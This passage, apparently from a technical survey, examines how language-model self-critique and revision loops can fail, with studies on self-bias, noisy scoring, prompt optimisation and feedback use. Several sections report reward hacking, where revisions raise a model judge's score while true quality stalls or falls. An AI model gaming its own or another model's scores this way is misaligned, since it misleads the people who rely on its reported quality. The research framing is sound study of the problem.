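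A critique can also repeat the previous one when the program gives the critic the whole conversation, because the critic reads its own earlier approval before commenting again. By the fifth round, the log may contain five favourable comments all based on one reading of the code.

Revisions also drift towards what the critic rates highly. A critic biased towards tidy code may suggest clearer names, then more comments, then an example. Each suggestion is reasonable, and the critic's ratings rise as the reviser makes the changes, but the function still fails eight tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means improving the score on a stand-in for the real goal without making progress on the goal itself.

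When a critic wrongly approves a faulty answer, the loop ends before the fault is fixed. Suppose this happens one time in ten. If the fault survives every revision and the critic's mistakes are independent, the chance of stopping on a faulty answer within five rounds is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%. In practice the mistakes are often not independent, and a critic that can't detect the fault will approve the first draft every time.

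Feedback can get worse from round to round even if no error builds on another. A critic finds the obvious faults first, and once the reviser has fixed them, most of the remaining faults are ones the critic can't see. Worse advice in later rounds therefore doesn't prove that earlier mistakes caused it. To find out, an evaluator can show the critic the same late draft with and without the earlier conversation and compare the comments. (Critics can also go out of date when training changes the model they judge, which is a separate problem that a later section covers.)

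### An illustration with five rounds

The numbers in this example are invented. Correct advice adds one point to an answer's score, and wrong advice removes one. If a share $p_t$ of the advice is right in round $t$, the average gain after $T$ rounds is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[p_t - (1-p_t)\big] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (2p_t - 1).$$

The table compares a critic that stays equally reliable with one whose reliability falls by ten percentage points a round.

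| Round | Steady critic: advice right | Total gain | Declining critic: advice right | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.4 | 70% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.8 | 60% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 70% | 1.2 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 70% | 1.6 | 40% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 70% | 2.0 | 30% | 0.0 |

With the declining critic, the gain peaks after two or three rounds and is gone after five. Individual loops vary a lot around these averages. About one loop in six ends below its starting score even with the steady critic, and half of the loops do with the declining one.

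Here, a wrong edit removes as many points as a right one adds, so advice helps on average only while it is right more than half the time. More generally, if right advice adds $g$ points and wrong advice removes $l$, the break-even reliability is $l/(g+l)$. When an answer is already good, right advice can add little and wrong advice can remove a lot, so the critic may need to be more reliable in later rounds, when its advice is likely to be getting worse.

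### Two experiments from 2024

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 edit 23 college application essays over five rounds, with one model acting as both author and judge. In each round, the judge wrote feedback and scored each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style and overall quality. The author read both and rewrote the essay.

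The team also collected scores from outside the loop. A separate judge, using the same model and instructions, scored each essay without seeing the conversation. Three people scored each essay by the same rubric, and nobody saw more than one version from the same loop.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop agreed with people about the original essays but scored the edited ones much higher than they did. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. The separate judge's scores stayed close to the human scores throughout. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model. But the separate judge was the same model too and didn't inflate its scores, so something about taking part in the conversation must also have contributed.

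The experiment also varied whether the author and judge could each see one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant, but each combination used only 23 essays, so the experiment could have missed a real gap. The results also don't support a simple rule that less history is better, because one model saw three rounds in the mismatched combinations, which is more than either saw when both were limited to one.

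GPT-4 showed a milder version of the problem. Its scores were higher than the human scores in the middle rounds, but the human scores rose towards the end. With GPT-3.5, human scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For the other qualities, they levelled off after one revision or fell in the last few.

#### Measuring self-bias

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, a different group from the Xu and colleagues cited earlier, measured how far models overrate their own work. They define self-bias as the average difference between the score a model gives its own output, $\hat{q}_i$, and the output's true quality, $q_i$:

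$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{q}_i - q_i).$$

Large positive and negative errors can cancel out in an average, so they also used distance skewness, which is 0 when the errors are symmetrical around zero and rises towards 1 as the errors gather on one side.

Six models translated Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, wrote texts that used about 30 given concepts, and worked on mathematics problems. They criticised and revised their own output for up to ten rounds. When criticising, a model saw only the latest version, and a revision replaced that version only if the model gave it a higher score.

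Self-bias grew on all three tasks. Translation scores ranged from −25 to a perfect 0, with one point off for each minor error and five for each major one. The team usually estimated true quality with BLEURT, a metric that compares a translation with a reference, but a graduate student also scored some of the translations from Yoruba. The table shows self-bias measured against the student's scores.

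| Model | Self-bias before revision | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student found no measurable improvement in the translations. One original sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4 translated this as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored it −11. Over two revisions, GPT-4 changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "added" to "clarified" and then "elaborated". It then gave the result a perfect score, while the human score was still −11.

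The revisions did score higher on an automatic metric for fluency and ease of understanding. The models also seemed to favour their own style. When they paraphrased another system's translations, quality fell but their self-bias rose.

Some of the growth in self-bias probably came from the rule for keeping revisions. If a model's scores contain errors, the versions it scores highest will tend to be ones it has overrated. Xu and colleagues also showed this effect without any revision, by having models write up to 32 translations of each sentence and pick the one they scored highest. Going from 1 translation to 32 raised self-bias from 8.75 to 20.9 for LLaMA2-7B and from 12.4 to 18.5 for Mixtral.

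Larger models did better, with self-bias levelling off after the fifth round for the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2 but continuing to grow for the 7- and 13-billion versions. Outside feedback also helped. InstructScore, a model that compares a translation with a reference, gave the reviser the location, type and severity of errors, but no corrections. With this feedback, translations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini improved over the rounds, and the human score for the sentence about mice rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions. Systems in use rarely have a reference translation, so an ordinary outside critic would probably help less.

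### What newer models do

Newer models are more likely to stop improving than to get worse. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 subjects, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten items, and GPT-4.1 judged whether an answer met each one. The models had up to five turns. In one condition, they had to find their own mistakes without any written critique and could stop early. In the other, they were told after each turn which items they had missed. The table gives the percentage of answers that met the whole checklist.

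| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, no feedback | Fifth turn, told what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

The stronger models could fix their answers once they knew what was wrong, so the main difficulty was finding the faults. When Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the full checklist without being told which items it had missed, it reached 75.8%. When models were told about only half of the items, they addressed those and mostly left the others unfixed. The scores with feedback overstate how well the models can revise, because the models were told exactly what the grader would look for.

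Most models stopped after three or four turns on average, even though fewer than a third of the best model's answers met the whole checklist. Models that continued for longer tended to score lower, but they were also the weaker open models, so this doesn't show that the extra turns did harm.

An average can also stay flat while many individual judgments change. The share of DeepSeek-R1's answers that met the whole checklist hardly moved between its second and third turns, from 8.5% to 8.6%. Over the same turns, 19.1% of judgments went from right to wrong and only 8.1% from wrong to right. These must be judgments of checklist items, since far fewer than 19.1% of its answers met the whole checklist.

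#### Critics that accept the first draft

Qin, Cao and Xie (2026), in *ATLAS*, found that even Claude Sonnet 4.6 approves its own work too easily, as the much weaker ChatGPT did in the original Self-Refine study. In their version of Self-Refine, the loop ended as soon as the critic judged a draft correct, and on most questions the critic approved the first draft. They also ran a version that told the critic not to accept any draft until the reviser had produced at least two new ones.

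| Test | Questions | One attempt | Critic may stop at once | At least two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Verified (expert questions) | 100 | 48.0% | 53.0% | 58.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 175 | 77.1% | 80.6% | 82.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 198 | 83.3% | 82.8% | 85.4% |
| BabyVision (visual puzzles) | 388 | 19.6% | 21.4% | 21.1% |

The longer loop solved five more questions on HLE-Verified, three more on LiveCodeBench and five more on GPQA-Diamond, but one fewer on BabyVision. These differences are small. The critic in the longer loop also had a different prompt, with instructions to set the draft's reasoning aside, form its own view and look for the weakest step and any hidden assumptions. The gain may have come from this more sceptical reading, the extra rounds, or both.

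#### Old drafts pull new ones towards the same mistakes

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model sees a wrong solution before writing its own. They chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time, and told each model to check the solution it was shown before writing its own. On 13 competition problems from 2025, sampled 16 times each, accuracy fell from 51.9% to 18.8% for GPT-OSS-20B, from 87.5% to 81.7% for GPT-5 and from 94.2% to 90.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. On some other problem sets, the strongest models lost little or no accuracy.

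Labelling the draft as wrong and warning the model not to copy it didn't solve the problem. On a number puzzle whose solutions have a clear structure, the new solutions still resembled the wrong draft more than solutions written from scratch did. So even when a critique correctly says an answer is wrong, the reviser may still write a similar one.

When GPT-OSS-20B revised its own answers, its accuracy declined from round to round. Accuracy improved when the model wrote independent answers and a program took the most common one.

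Errors don't always grow with repeated revision. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and found that successive rounds kept correcting wrong answers while spoiling relatively few correct ones. An explicit critique step helped in most settings. The method requires running several revision loops instead of one, but it takes a majority vote over their answers at the end, so one bad revision rarely decides the result.

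### Keeping the best version

The most direct protection is to score every version with the target metric and return the one with the highest score. If $s(y_t)$ is the score of the version from round $t$ and $b_t$ is the best score so far, then

$$b_t = \max\big(b_{t-1},\, s(y_t)\big) \ge b_{t-1}.$$

If the score is exact, $b_t$ can't fall, however bad the feedback is. In the illustration above, suppose the program discards each revision that lowers the score and continues from the previous version. Wrong advice then wastes a round but doesn't lower the score. After five rounds, the declining critic produces an average gain of 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.5 points instead of zero.

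The cost of scoring depends on the metric. Running ten tests on a short program is almost free. Human scores are expensive, and Pan and colleagues needed 1,380 of them to cover the 460 essay versions that each model produced. When human judgment is the standard, the budget may cover scores for only the first version and one or two later ones.

The model's own opinion is a poor substitute for the target metric. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had models write several answers to each question and pick the best. The chosen answers were better than randomly picked ones by a statistically significant margin in only 2 of 56 experiments. Many of the other differences were small but positive, so the models may have had a slight ability to choose. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may choose better. A designer should test that ability before relying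 on it.

#### Lucky errors

A noisy score weakens the guarantee. Suppose a loop produces five versions that all deserve a 6, and a judge gives each one a 5, 6 or 7 with equal probability. The highest of the five scores will average about 6.9, which looks like a gain of almost a point even though nothing has improved. The loop can also replace an answer with a worse one. If the current version deserves a 6, its revision deserves a 5, and the judge errs in the same way on both, the revision will get the higher score one time in nine.

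Tests that always give the same result for the same program can have this problem too. They cover only some of the possible inputs, so a loop that picks the code with the highest pass rate may pick code that happens to suit those inputs.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in programs that rewrite prompts rather than single answers. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions (TREC), classifying bank customers' queries (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each round, the model was given four failures and wrote four new versions of the instructions. The program tested these on a fixed set of items and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang used a separate set of 600 items to measure how good each choice really was.

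If the difference between two prompts' results on a single item has variance $v$, the standard error of the measured difference over $n$ items is $\sqrt{v/n}$. In these experiments $v$ was between about 0.03 and 0.2, which gives a standard error of 4 to 11 percentage points with 16 items and 1 to 3 points with 256. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, so the program had many chances to accept a bad rewrite that scored well by chance. By the end, the score on the selection items was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

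The problem was clearest when the starting prompt was already good. The table shows this, in percentage points, for a loop using Qwen3.5-4B and for GEPA, the prompt-improving method described earlier, starting from its own best result. Reported gains were measured on the items used for selection, and real gains on the separate 600 items.

| Method and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Real gain | Reported gain, 256 items | Real gain |
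|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen loop, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen loop, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

These averages come from only a few runs, but four extra runs of the Qwen loop confirmed that it overstated its gains far more with 16 items than with 256.

More test items make the reported gain more accurate, but they don't always lead to a better prompt. Real gains grew with the number of items for Qwen2.5 models on TREC, but not on GSM8K. With GEPA, real gains didn't grow on TREC or Banking77, probably because a small test set leaves more of the budget for trying new prompts. After the same number of test calls, GEPA had found 91 prompts with 16 items and 9 with 256 items.

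Demanding stronger evidence before accepting a change didn't help in these experiments. Hu and Tang tried choosing a rewrite on half of the items and confirming it on the other half. The final prompts scored 1.6 points lower on average than with the simple rule, a difference small enough to be chance. Requiring a statistically significant improvement lowered scores on TREC by 7.4 and 12.3 points with the two model sizes, because the program rejected many real improvements.

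Lucky scores may also make the simple rule stricter than it looks. Once a version with a lucky score is kept, the next one has to beat an inflated score. This blocks some bad revisions, but it can also block good ones. Hu and Tang's results fit this account but don't establish it.

A small extra test can at least show whether the reported gain is real. Testing the first and last prompts on 64 items that the loop had never used removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop used. An error of 5.7 points is small enough to detect a false gain of 15 points but too large to confirm a real gain of 3. For single answers, the equivalent is to hold back some tests or have a fresh judge score the first and chosen versions.

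### Limiting what the critic and reviser can see

Hiding earlier critiques from the critic stops it from reading and repeating its own approval. The best evidence for hiding them comes from the essay experiment, where a separate judge that saw no history gave scores that stayed close to the human ones. But that judge only scored essays, and nobody tested whether its feedback would have produced better revisions. Hiding the history also isn't enough by itself, because self-bias still grew in the translation experiments, where the critic saw only the latest version.

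The main drawback of showing the critic only the current draft is that it can't see what the reviser has already tried. It may ask for a longer introduction in one round and a shorter one in the next. The original Self-Refine loop sensibly shows the critic only the task and the current answer, while the reviser sees everything. But Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that a full history of failed drafts can mislead the reviser. A short list of changes that didn't work may be a better compromise, though none of these experiments tested one. Cheng and colleagues did try having the model rewrite or filter the wrong drafts first, which recovered some but not all of the lost accuracy.

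The main method in *ATLAS* generates a fresh solution each time, without using the old draft. A controlling model reads all the solutions, decides when to stop and writes the final answer. Compared with the loop that made at least two revisions, this method scored two points lower on HLE-Verified, the same on LiveCodeBench, half a point higher on GPQA-Diamond and 2.6 points higher on BabyVision. It also cost less on average over the last two tests. Fresh attempts suit short problems with one right answer better than long reports, where starting again would throw away good work along with the faults.

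### Using a scorer outside the loop

The scorer that decides which version to keep should have information that the critic and reviser lack, such as test results, a reference answer or retrieved documents. Using a different model as the scorer without such information helps less, because both models may rate the same wrong answer highly. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a study of models trained against a judge, concludes that a judge without a reference measures how plausible an answer is rather than whether it is correct. It advises treating any improvement measured this way as suspect until an independent check confirms it.

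Running such a judge more often won't fix a consistent error. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work on agents that keep a library of reusable skills and drop the ones that fail. Once the judge approves failures too often, collecting more of its verdicts no longer identifies which skills to drop.

Many designers have already moved to outside checks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), another survey, reports that almost every new system it covers ties its critiques to something external, such as running the code, and that papers on models correcting themselves without help have become rare. In *WinSyn* (2026), for example, which builds question-answering tests for businesses, one prompt generates the material and another criticises it against a rubric. A rule-based program then decides whether to accept the result, so praise from the critic can't end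 the loop. Such a program can only check what its rules cover, so it suits structured material better than essays.

If the reviser sees the outside scores, repeated revision can start to exploit that scorer's weaknesses too. It helps to keep one more check hidden from both the critic and the reviser, and to use it only on finished results.

### Setting a minimum and maximum number of rounds

Requiring at least one or two sceptical reviews protects against a critic that approves the first draft, and is a reasonable starting point given the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6. This adds extra calls for answers that were already right, and each forced revision could spoil one of them. The program should therefore keep the first draft and return it unless a later version scores higher. If no target score is available, requiring a second review is safer than requiring a second revision.

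Capping the number of rounds limits both drift and processing time. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) found that quality levelled off after about three rounds while processing time kept rising, and set its limit at three. In Hu and Tang's experiments, when Qwen3.5-4B started from a one-sentence prompt, the first round of rewriting produced about as much improvement as the whole run. These results suggest a low limit, but the best number depends on the critic and the task.

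The evaluator can use a pilot to set the maximum number of rounds. They run the loop on a few dozen tasks for more rounds than it is likely to need, score every version with the target metric, and set the maximum at the round where the average score stops rising. The evaluator should also count how many answers each round fixes and how many it makes worse. A round that fixes ten answers and spoils ten leaves the average unchanged, but if the program has a good enough score to choose between versions, it could keep the ten fixes and return to the earlier versions of the spoiled answers.

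Many loops stop as soon as an answer reaches a passing score. If the score is noisy, each round gives a faulty answer another chance to pass by luck. Scoring the answer again and requiring it to pass both times reduces this risk. If a judge passes faulty answers one time in ten and its errors are independent, the chance of accepting a faulty answer within five rounds falls from 41% to about 5%. But if the judge also fails one correct answer in ten, requiring two passes sends 19% of correct answers back for another revision.

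## Testing whether the reviser uses the feedback

A critique can help or harm a revision only if the reviser acts on it. If answers improve just as much after false feedback as after true feedback, disagreement between the feedback and the score matters less than it seems, and better critiques may not be worth the effort. This objection is serious because a second attempt can succeed by chance, a capable reviser may find the fault without help, and a program that keeps the best-scoring version will discard many bad revisions.

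### A controlled comparison

To test the objection, an evaluator gives one reviser a fixed set of answers and changes only the message that accompanies each answer. For the date function, the messages might be these:

| Message | Example |
|---|---|
| True feedback | "It compares the dates as text, so it ranks some of them wrongly." |
| Feedback on another answer | "The loop skips the last entry in the list." |
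| Reversed feedback | "The date comparison is correct, so leave it as it is." |
| Bare score | "2 out of 10." |
| Request to try again | "Write another version." |

If the reviser does better with feedback on the answer being revised than with feedback on another answer, it is using the feedback's specific content. If feedback on another answer works better than a request to try again, even irrelevant comments help, perhaps by prompting a more careful reading. Giving the reviser only the score shows how much it gains from knowing that the answer is poor. Giving it reversed feedback shows whether it will keep a fault because the critic praised it.

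The true feedback has to come from someone who has checked it, because the critic's ordinary comments may already contain the errors under study. As in the swap test, the borrowed feedback should come from a similar attempt at the same task, so that the mismatch isn't obvious. The sample should include some answers that already pass, since false criticism can make those worse. The target metric then scores every revision.

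Small tests can miss real differences. If two messages lead to different results on 20% of answers, a test with 100 answers has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so it could easily miss a real difference of five points.

### Prompt optimisation with wrong answers

*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for the objection. In ordinary training, a gradient shows how to change a model's parameters to reduce its error. Textual-gradient methods use written feedback in the same way to improve a prompt. A model answers some questions, and a template places each answer beside the correct one. The model then writes how its answers should change, then how the prompt should change to produce such answers, and finally rewrites the prompt. If the feedback worked like a gradient, replacing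 the correct answers with wrong ones would push the prompt in the wrong direction.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did every step on three tasks: graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond), puzzles about who is lying (Web of Lies) and arithmetic with invented operators (Multistep Arithmetic). In each run, it started with a simple prompt and rewrote it ten times, each time using three of 30 training questions. Runs used correct answers, wrong answers or no answers. The wrong answer was the next option in GPQA, a random answer in Web of Lies, and the true answer plus a random whole number from −10 to 10 in Multistep Arithmetic.

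In "naive" runs, each new prompt replaced the old one. In "validated" runs, the program generated three new prompts, tested them on 50 other questions and kept the best one if it beat the current prompt. In other runs, a critic that couldn't see the correct answers judged the model's output right or wrong, or scored it from 0 to 100. The program improved the critic's own prompt by comparing its judgments with the correct answers.

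| Change | GPQA | Web of Lies | Multistep Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answers instead of correct ones | No significant loss | No significant loss | No significant loss |
| No reference answers | No significant loss | Significant loss in naive runs | No significant loss |
| Validation, using the template | No significant gain | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Validation, using the 0–100 critic | No significant gain | Significant gain | No significant gain |

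With the template, Melcer and colleagues compared correct and wrong answers twelve times and found no significant loss from wrong answers. The smallest p-value was about 0.2. Five of the p-values were above 0.5, which suggests that wrong answers did slightly better in those comparisons. The critic-based runs showed no significant loss either.

These tests could still have missed moderate effects. With 30 naive runs per condition, each test had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations). With five validated runs, the chance was 12%, so the validated comparisons are very weak evidence that wrong answers are harmless.

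#### Why wrong answers did so little harm

The team's explanation is that the optimised prompts mostly contained general advice, such as to reason step by step, keep answers within the length limit and avoid concluding "unknown". They rarely contained anything learned from a particular question. A model can reach this advice whether the reference answer is right or wrong. Even a wrong answer to a Web of Lies puzzle can show that the puzzle expects a definite answer, which may be why wrong answers did less damage there than missing ones.

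A longer experiment fits this account. The team trained the model on the same wrong answers for 100 rounds, and it still didn't learn to give them. Its accuracy on correct training answers also hardly changed after the first pass through the questions.

Asking the model to improve the prompt without any examples raised accuracy on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic. The full method with correct answers did better than that on Web of Lies and Multistep Arithmetic. So the examples helped, but their benefit doesn't seem to have depended on the reference answers being right.

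False feedback helped in one case. The model had answered "unknown" for all three people in a Web of Lies puzzle, and the critic scored this 0, claiming that all three were telling the truth. The score was right, but the critic's reason was false because one person's status was impossible to determine. The next prompt told the model that the puzzles were designed to have definite answers, and a later version said they "ALWAYS" were. This was untrue, but it raised accuracy because "unknown" was usually the wrong answer. Feedback that used correct answers typically led to softer advice to try several approaches first, which the model often followed only partly before giving up.

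#### What this shows about validation

Validation helped in the runs with the 0–100 critic on Web of Lies. Most of the benefit seems to have come from having more prompts to choose from, not from rejecting bad ones. In a follow-up with more runs, testing five new prompts per round clearly beat the naive method, but testing one did not.

Wrong answers may do more harm when the program also uses them to choose between prompts. In Multistep Arithmetic, validating with wrong answers instead of correct ones lowered accuracy. This test was exploratory, with five runs per condition, and the result was barely statistically significant. The risk is still plausible, because a wrong validation answer can make the program keep a worse prompt, whereas a wrong training answer may still lead to sensible general advice.

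False critiques may still do harm when a reviser is repairing a single answer. A prompt has to work on many questions, so general advice is useful, but an answer may have a single fault that general advice won't fix. The experiment also corrupted the reference answers rather than the critiques, so Claude may have written partly sound feedback even when the reference was wrong. Melcer and colleagues used only one model and no coding tasks, and they warn that other models and starting prompts could give different results.

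### Scrambled feedback in molecule design

In *Feedback Descent*, false feedback did much more damage. A language model designed molecules to bind to six proteins, revising its best molecule so far in response to accumulated comments. The score combined predicted binding strength with how much the molecule resembled a usable drug. The paper compares the full method with three controls.

| What the model received | Average best score |
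|---|---|
| True feedback | 9.91 |
| Only whether the new molecule was better | 8.17 |
| No feedback, with independent attempts | 8.13 |
| Feedback shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

The gaps are large. In a database of about 260,000 molecules, the cutoff for the top 0.1% averaged 9.24. True feedback also did better than every control on all six proteins. The scrambled version used the same loop, which keeps the better molecule each time, but that didn't make up for useless comments.

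The paper concludes that scrambled feedback is worse than none because its average was lower, but the evidence is weak. Scrambled feedback did better than independent attempts on three of the six proteins, and nearly all of the average difference came from one protein, PPARG.

Partial scrambling gave uneven results on the three proteins tested. The average score was 10.1 with no scrambling, 8.9 with a quarter of the comments scrambled, 9.3 with half and 7.3 with all of them. The paper describes this as a graceful decline, although scrambling half did less harm on average than scrambling a quarter. It also reports that two of the proteins stayed above the cutoff for the top 0.1% of the database with half the comments scrambled, but one of them, PGR, scored 8.92, below the cutoff of 9.26.

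The results probably differ from those for prompt optimisation because of what the feedback contained. The comments on molecules drew on computed chemical properties, simulated binding and comparisons with known compounds, much of which a language model couldn't work out from the molecule's formula. False feedback should matter most when true feedback contains information the reviser lacks. The molecule loop also ran for 1,000 steps rather than ten.

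#### Following feedback and scoring higher

The paper also tests more directly whether the reviser used the feedback. A judge model was given a new molecule, the true feedback and a scrambled alternative, and chose which feedback the molecule followed more closely. It picked the true feedback in 81% of 400 comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. If the judge guessed whenever it couldn't tell, it recognised the influence of the feedback in about 62% of cases.

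The judge could match some new molecules to their true feedback even if the model had ignored it, because each new molecule resembles the one it came from and the feedback may describe features they share. A stricter test would be to generate molecules from the same starting point with scrambled feedback and check how often the judge still matches them to the true feedback.

A reviser can also follow feedback without scoring higher. If it acts on the false claim about the date function's loop, the function still fails eight tests. An evaluator therefore needs to measure both. The 81% suggests that the comments influenced the molecules, and the scores in the table show that true comments led to better molecules.

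### When accurate feedback doesn't help

Even accurate feedback may not produce a correct answer. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a solver attempted a problem and, if its answer was wrong, received feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds in all. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the strongest feedback after seeing the correct answer and, where available, a full solution. A filter hid the final answer from the solver. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks included mathematics, science and general knowledge.

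Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds, then more slowly. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best solvers ended 15 to 25 percentage points below the accuracy they would have reached if they had used all the sound feedback. On GPQA, the gap was 3 to 8 points.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the strongest feedback with the bare message "The answer is wrong!", using the Llama models. After ten rounds, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with the strongest feedback, 26.7 points more than with the bare message. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference is eight problems. On GPQA, it reached 96.5%, which was 10.6 points higher than with the bare message. The content of the feedback clearly mattered, although the solvers didn't use all of it.

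Solvers often repeated answers that had already been rejected. GPQA questions have four options, so eliminating each rejected option would guarantee the right answer by the fourth attempt, yet Maverick got only about 86% right with the bare message. Raising the randomness of its answers helped little. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

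OpenAI's o4-mini classified the problems that the two Claude solvers never solved. Depending on the task and solver, it attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning the solver failed to use clear and accurate feedback. These are shares of the remaining failures, so they don't mean that the solvers ignored most of their feedback. Some may rest on very few problems. The 85.7% for GPQA, for example, could be six out of seven. Human checkers agreed with o4-mini on 96% of a sample.

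"Resistance" may also be too strong a word. A solver can correctly interpret feedback that step three contains an arithmetic error and still be unable to do the arithmetic. No solver exceeded 20% when multiplying five-digit numbers under the rules of base 16. Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between failure to improve and the solver's confidence or its familiarity with the subject, and they leave the cause open.

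#### An older count of the reviser's mistakes

In the original Self-Refine study from 2023, Madaan and colleagues traced failed revisions to the critic's feedback far more often than to the reviser. They read 70 revisions of programs and mathematics answers, half successes and half failures. In the failures, the feedback misplaced the error in 33% of cases and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%. The reviser mishandled good feedback in only 6%.

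In 33% of the successes, the reviser fixed the answer even though the feedback was partly wrong. Revisers can therefore sometimes recover from faulty feedback, but we can't tell from this sample how often they do, because the team chose equal numbers of successes and failures. About a quarter of the sampled revisions with faulty feedback succeeded. If only a quarter of all revisions succeeded in normal use, and faulty feedback were as common among successes and among failures as it was here, that rate would fall to about one in ten.

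The study also tested uninformative feedback, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", and revision with no feedback at all.

| Task | First answer | No feedback | Generic feedback | Specific feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making programs faster (ChatGPT) | 23.9 | 24.8 | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| Inventing acronyms (GPT-3.5) | 41.6 | 48.0 | 54.0 | 56.4 |

Generic comments produced more than half of the gain on programs and more than four-fifths of it on acronyms. A third task, rewriting a text to reverse its sentiment, depended much more on the feedback's content. The score was 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

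The low share of reviser errors in Self-Refine seems to conflict with *Feedback Friction* because the two studies examined different kinds of failure. Self-Refine's critic had no access to the correct answer and often gave bad advice. The critic in *Feedback Friction* did have access, so more of the remaining failures came from the solver.

### Separating the score from the written feedback

A reviser can also learn from the score without reading any critique. In *Review, Refine, Repeat*, Chakraborty, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) showed a model its best and worst previous attempts, as ranked by a scoring program, and told it to improve on the best. In another version, they added written comments from a judge model. Gemini 1.5 Flash built web pages from sketches, and the table shows how closely the pages matched the intended layout. A single attempt scored 17.9.

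| Attempts | Best of several independent attempts | Shown best and worst attempts | With written comments too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.45 | 24.78 | 24.66 |
| 4 | 24.02 | 25.97 | 26.61 |
| 6 | 25.75 | 26.75 | 27.95 |

Most of the improvement came from making more attempts and seeing how they ranked. According to the paper's text, the judge's comments add another two to four points, but in this table they add at most 1.2, and nothing after two attempts.

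The researchers also reduced the randomness of the model's output, so that independent attempts were nearly identical. The best independent attempt then stopped improving at about 21.9, while the method that showed the model its earlier attempts reached about 26. This shows that the model learned something from its ranked attempts, but it doesn't measure the value of written feedback.

When Chakraborty and colleagues added noise to the score or made it less detailed, the method's advantage over independent attempts shrank. They didn't add errors to the written comments, so the experiment can't show how well the method tolerates false critiques. It does suggest that such a system needs a reliable score before better comments.

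### Reading the results

The controlled comparison can produce several patterns, and each points to a different repair.

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| True feedback clearly beats the other four messages | The reviser uses the content | Improve the critiques |
| All five bring the same improvement | Trying again does the work | Drop the critic and make more attempts |
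| True feedback and feedback on another answer both beat trying again, by similar amounts | General reminders help | Use a short fixed checklist |
| The bare score does as well as true feedback | The reviser can find the fault once it knows there is one | Send the score alone |
| True feedback does no better than trying again, but reversed feedback does worse | The reviser already knows what true feedback tells it, but false praise misleads it | Remove the critic or filter out contradictions |
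| No message brings any improvement | The reviser can't make the repair, or the feedback isn't detailed enough | Try fuller feedback, then a stronger reviser |

If true and reversed feedback lead to similar improvements, the evaluator should read some of the revisions before concluding that the reviser ignores the feedback. The reviser may have identified the reversed comments as false and corrected for them, or the target metric may be too coarse to detect the difference.

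The comparison also gives a rough estimate of what better critiques are worth. If a share $d$ of the critic's comments is false, and answers average a score of $s_{\text{true}}$ after true feedback and $s_{\text{false}}$ after false feedback, correcting every false comment would gain about

$$d\,(s_{\text{true}} - s_{\text{false}}).$$

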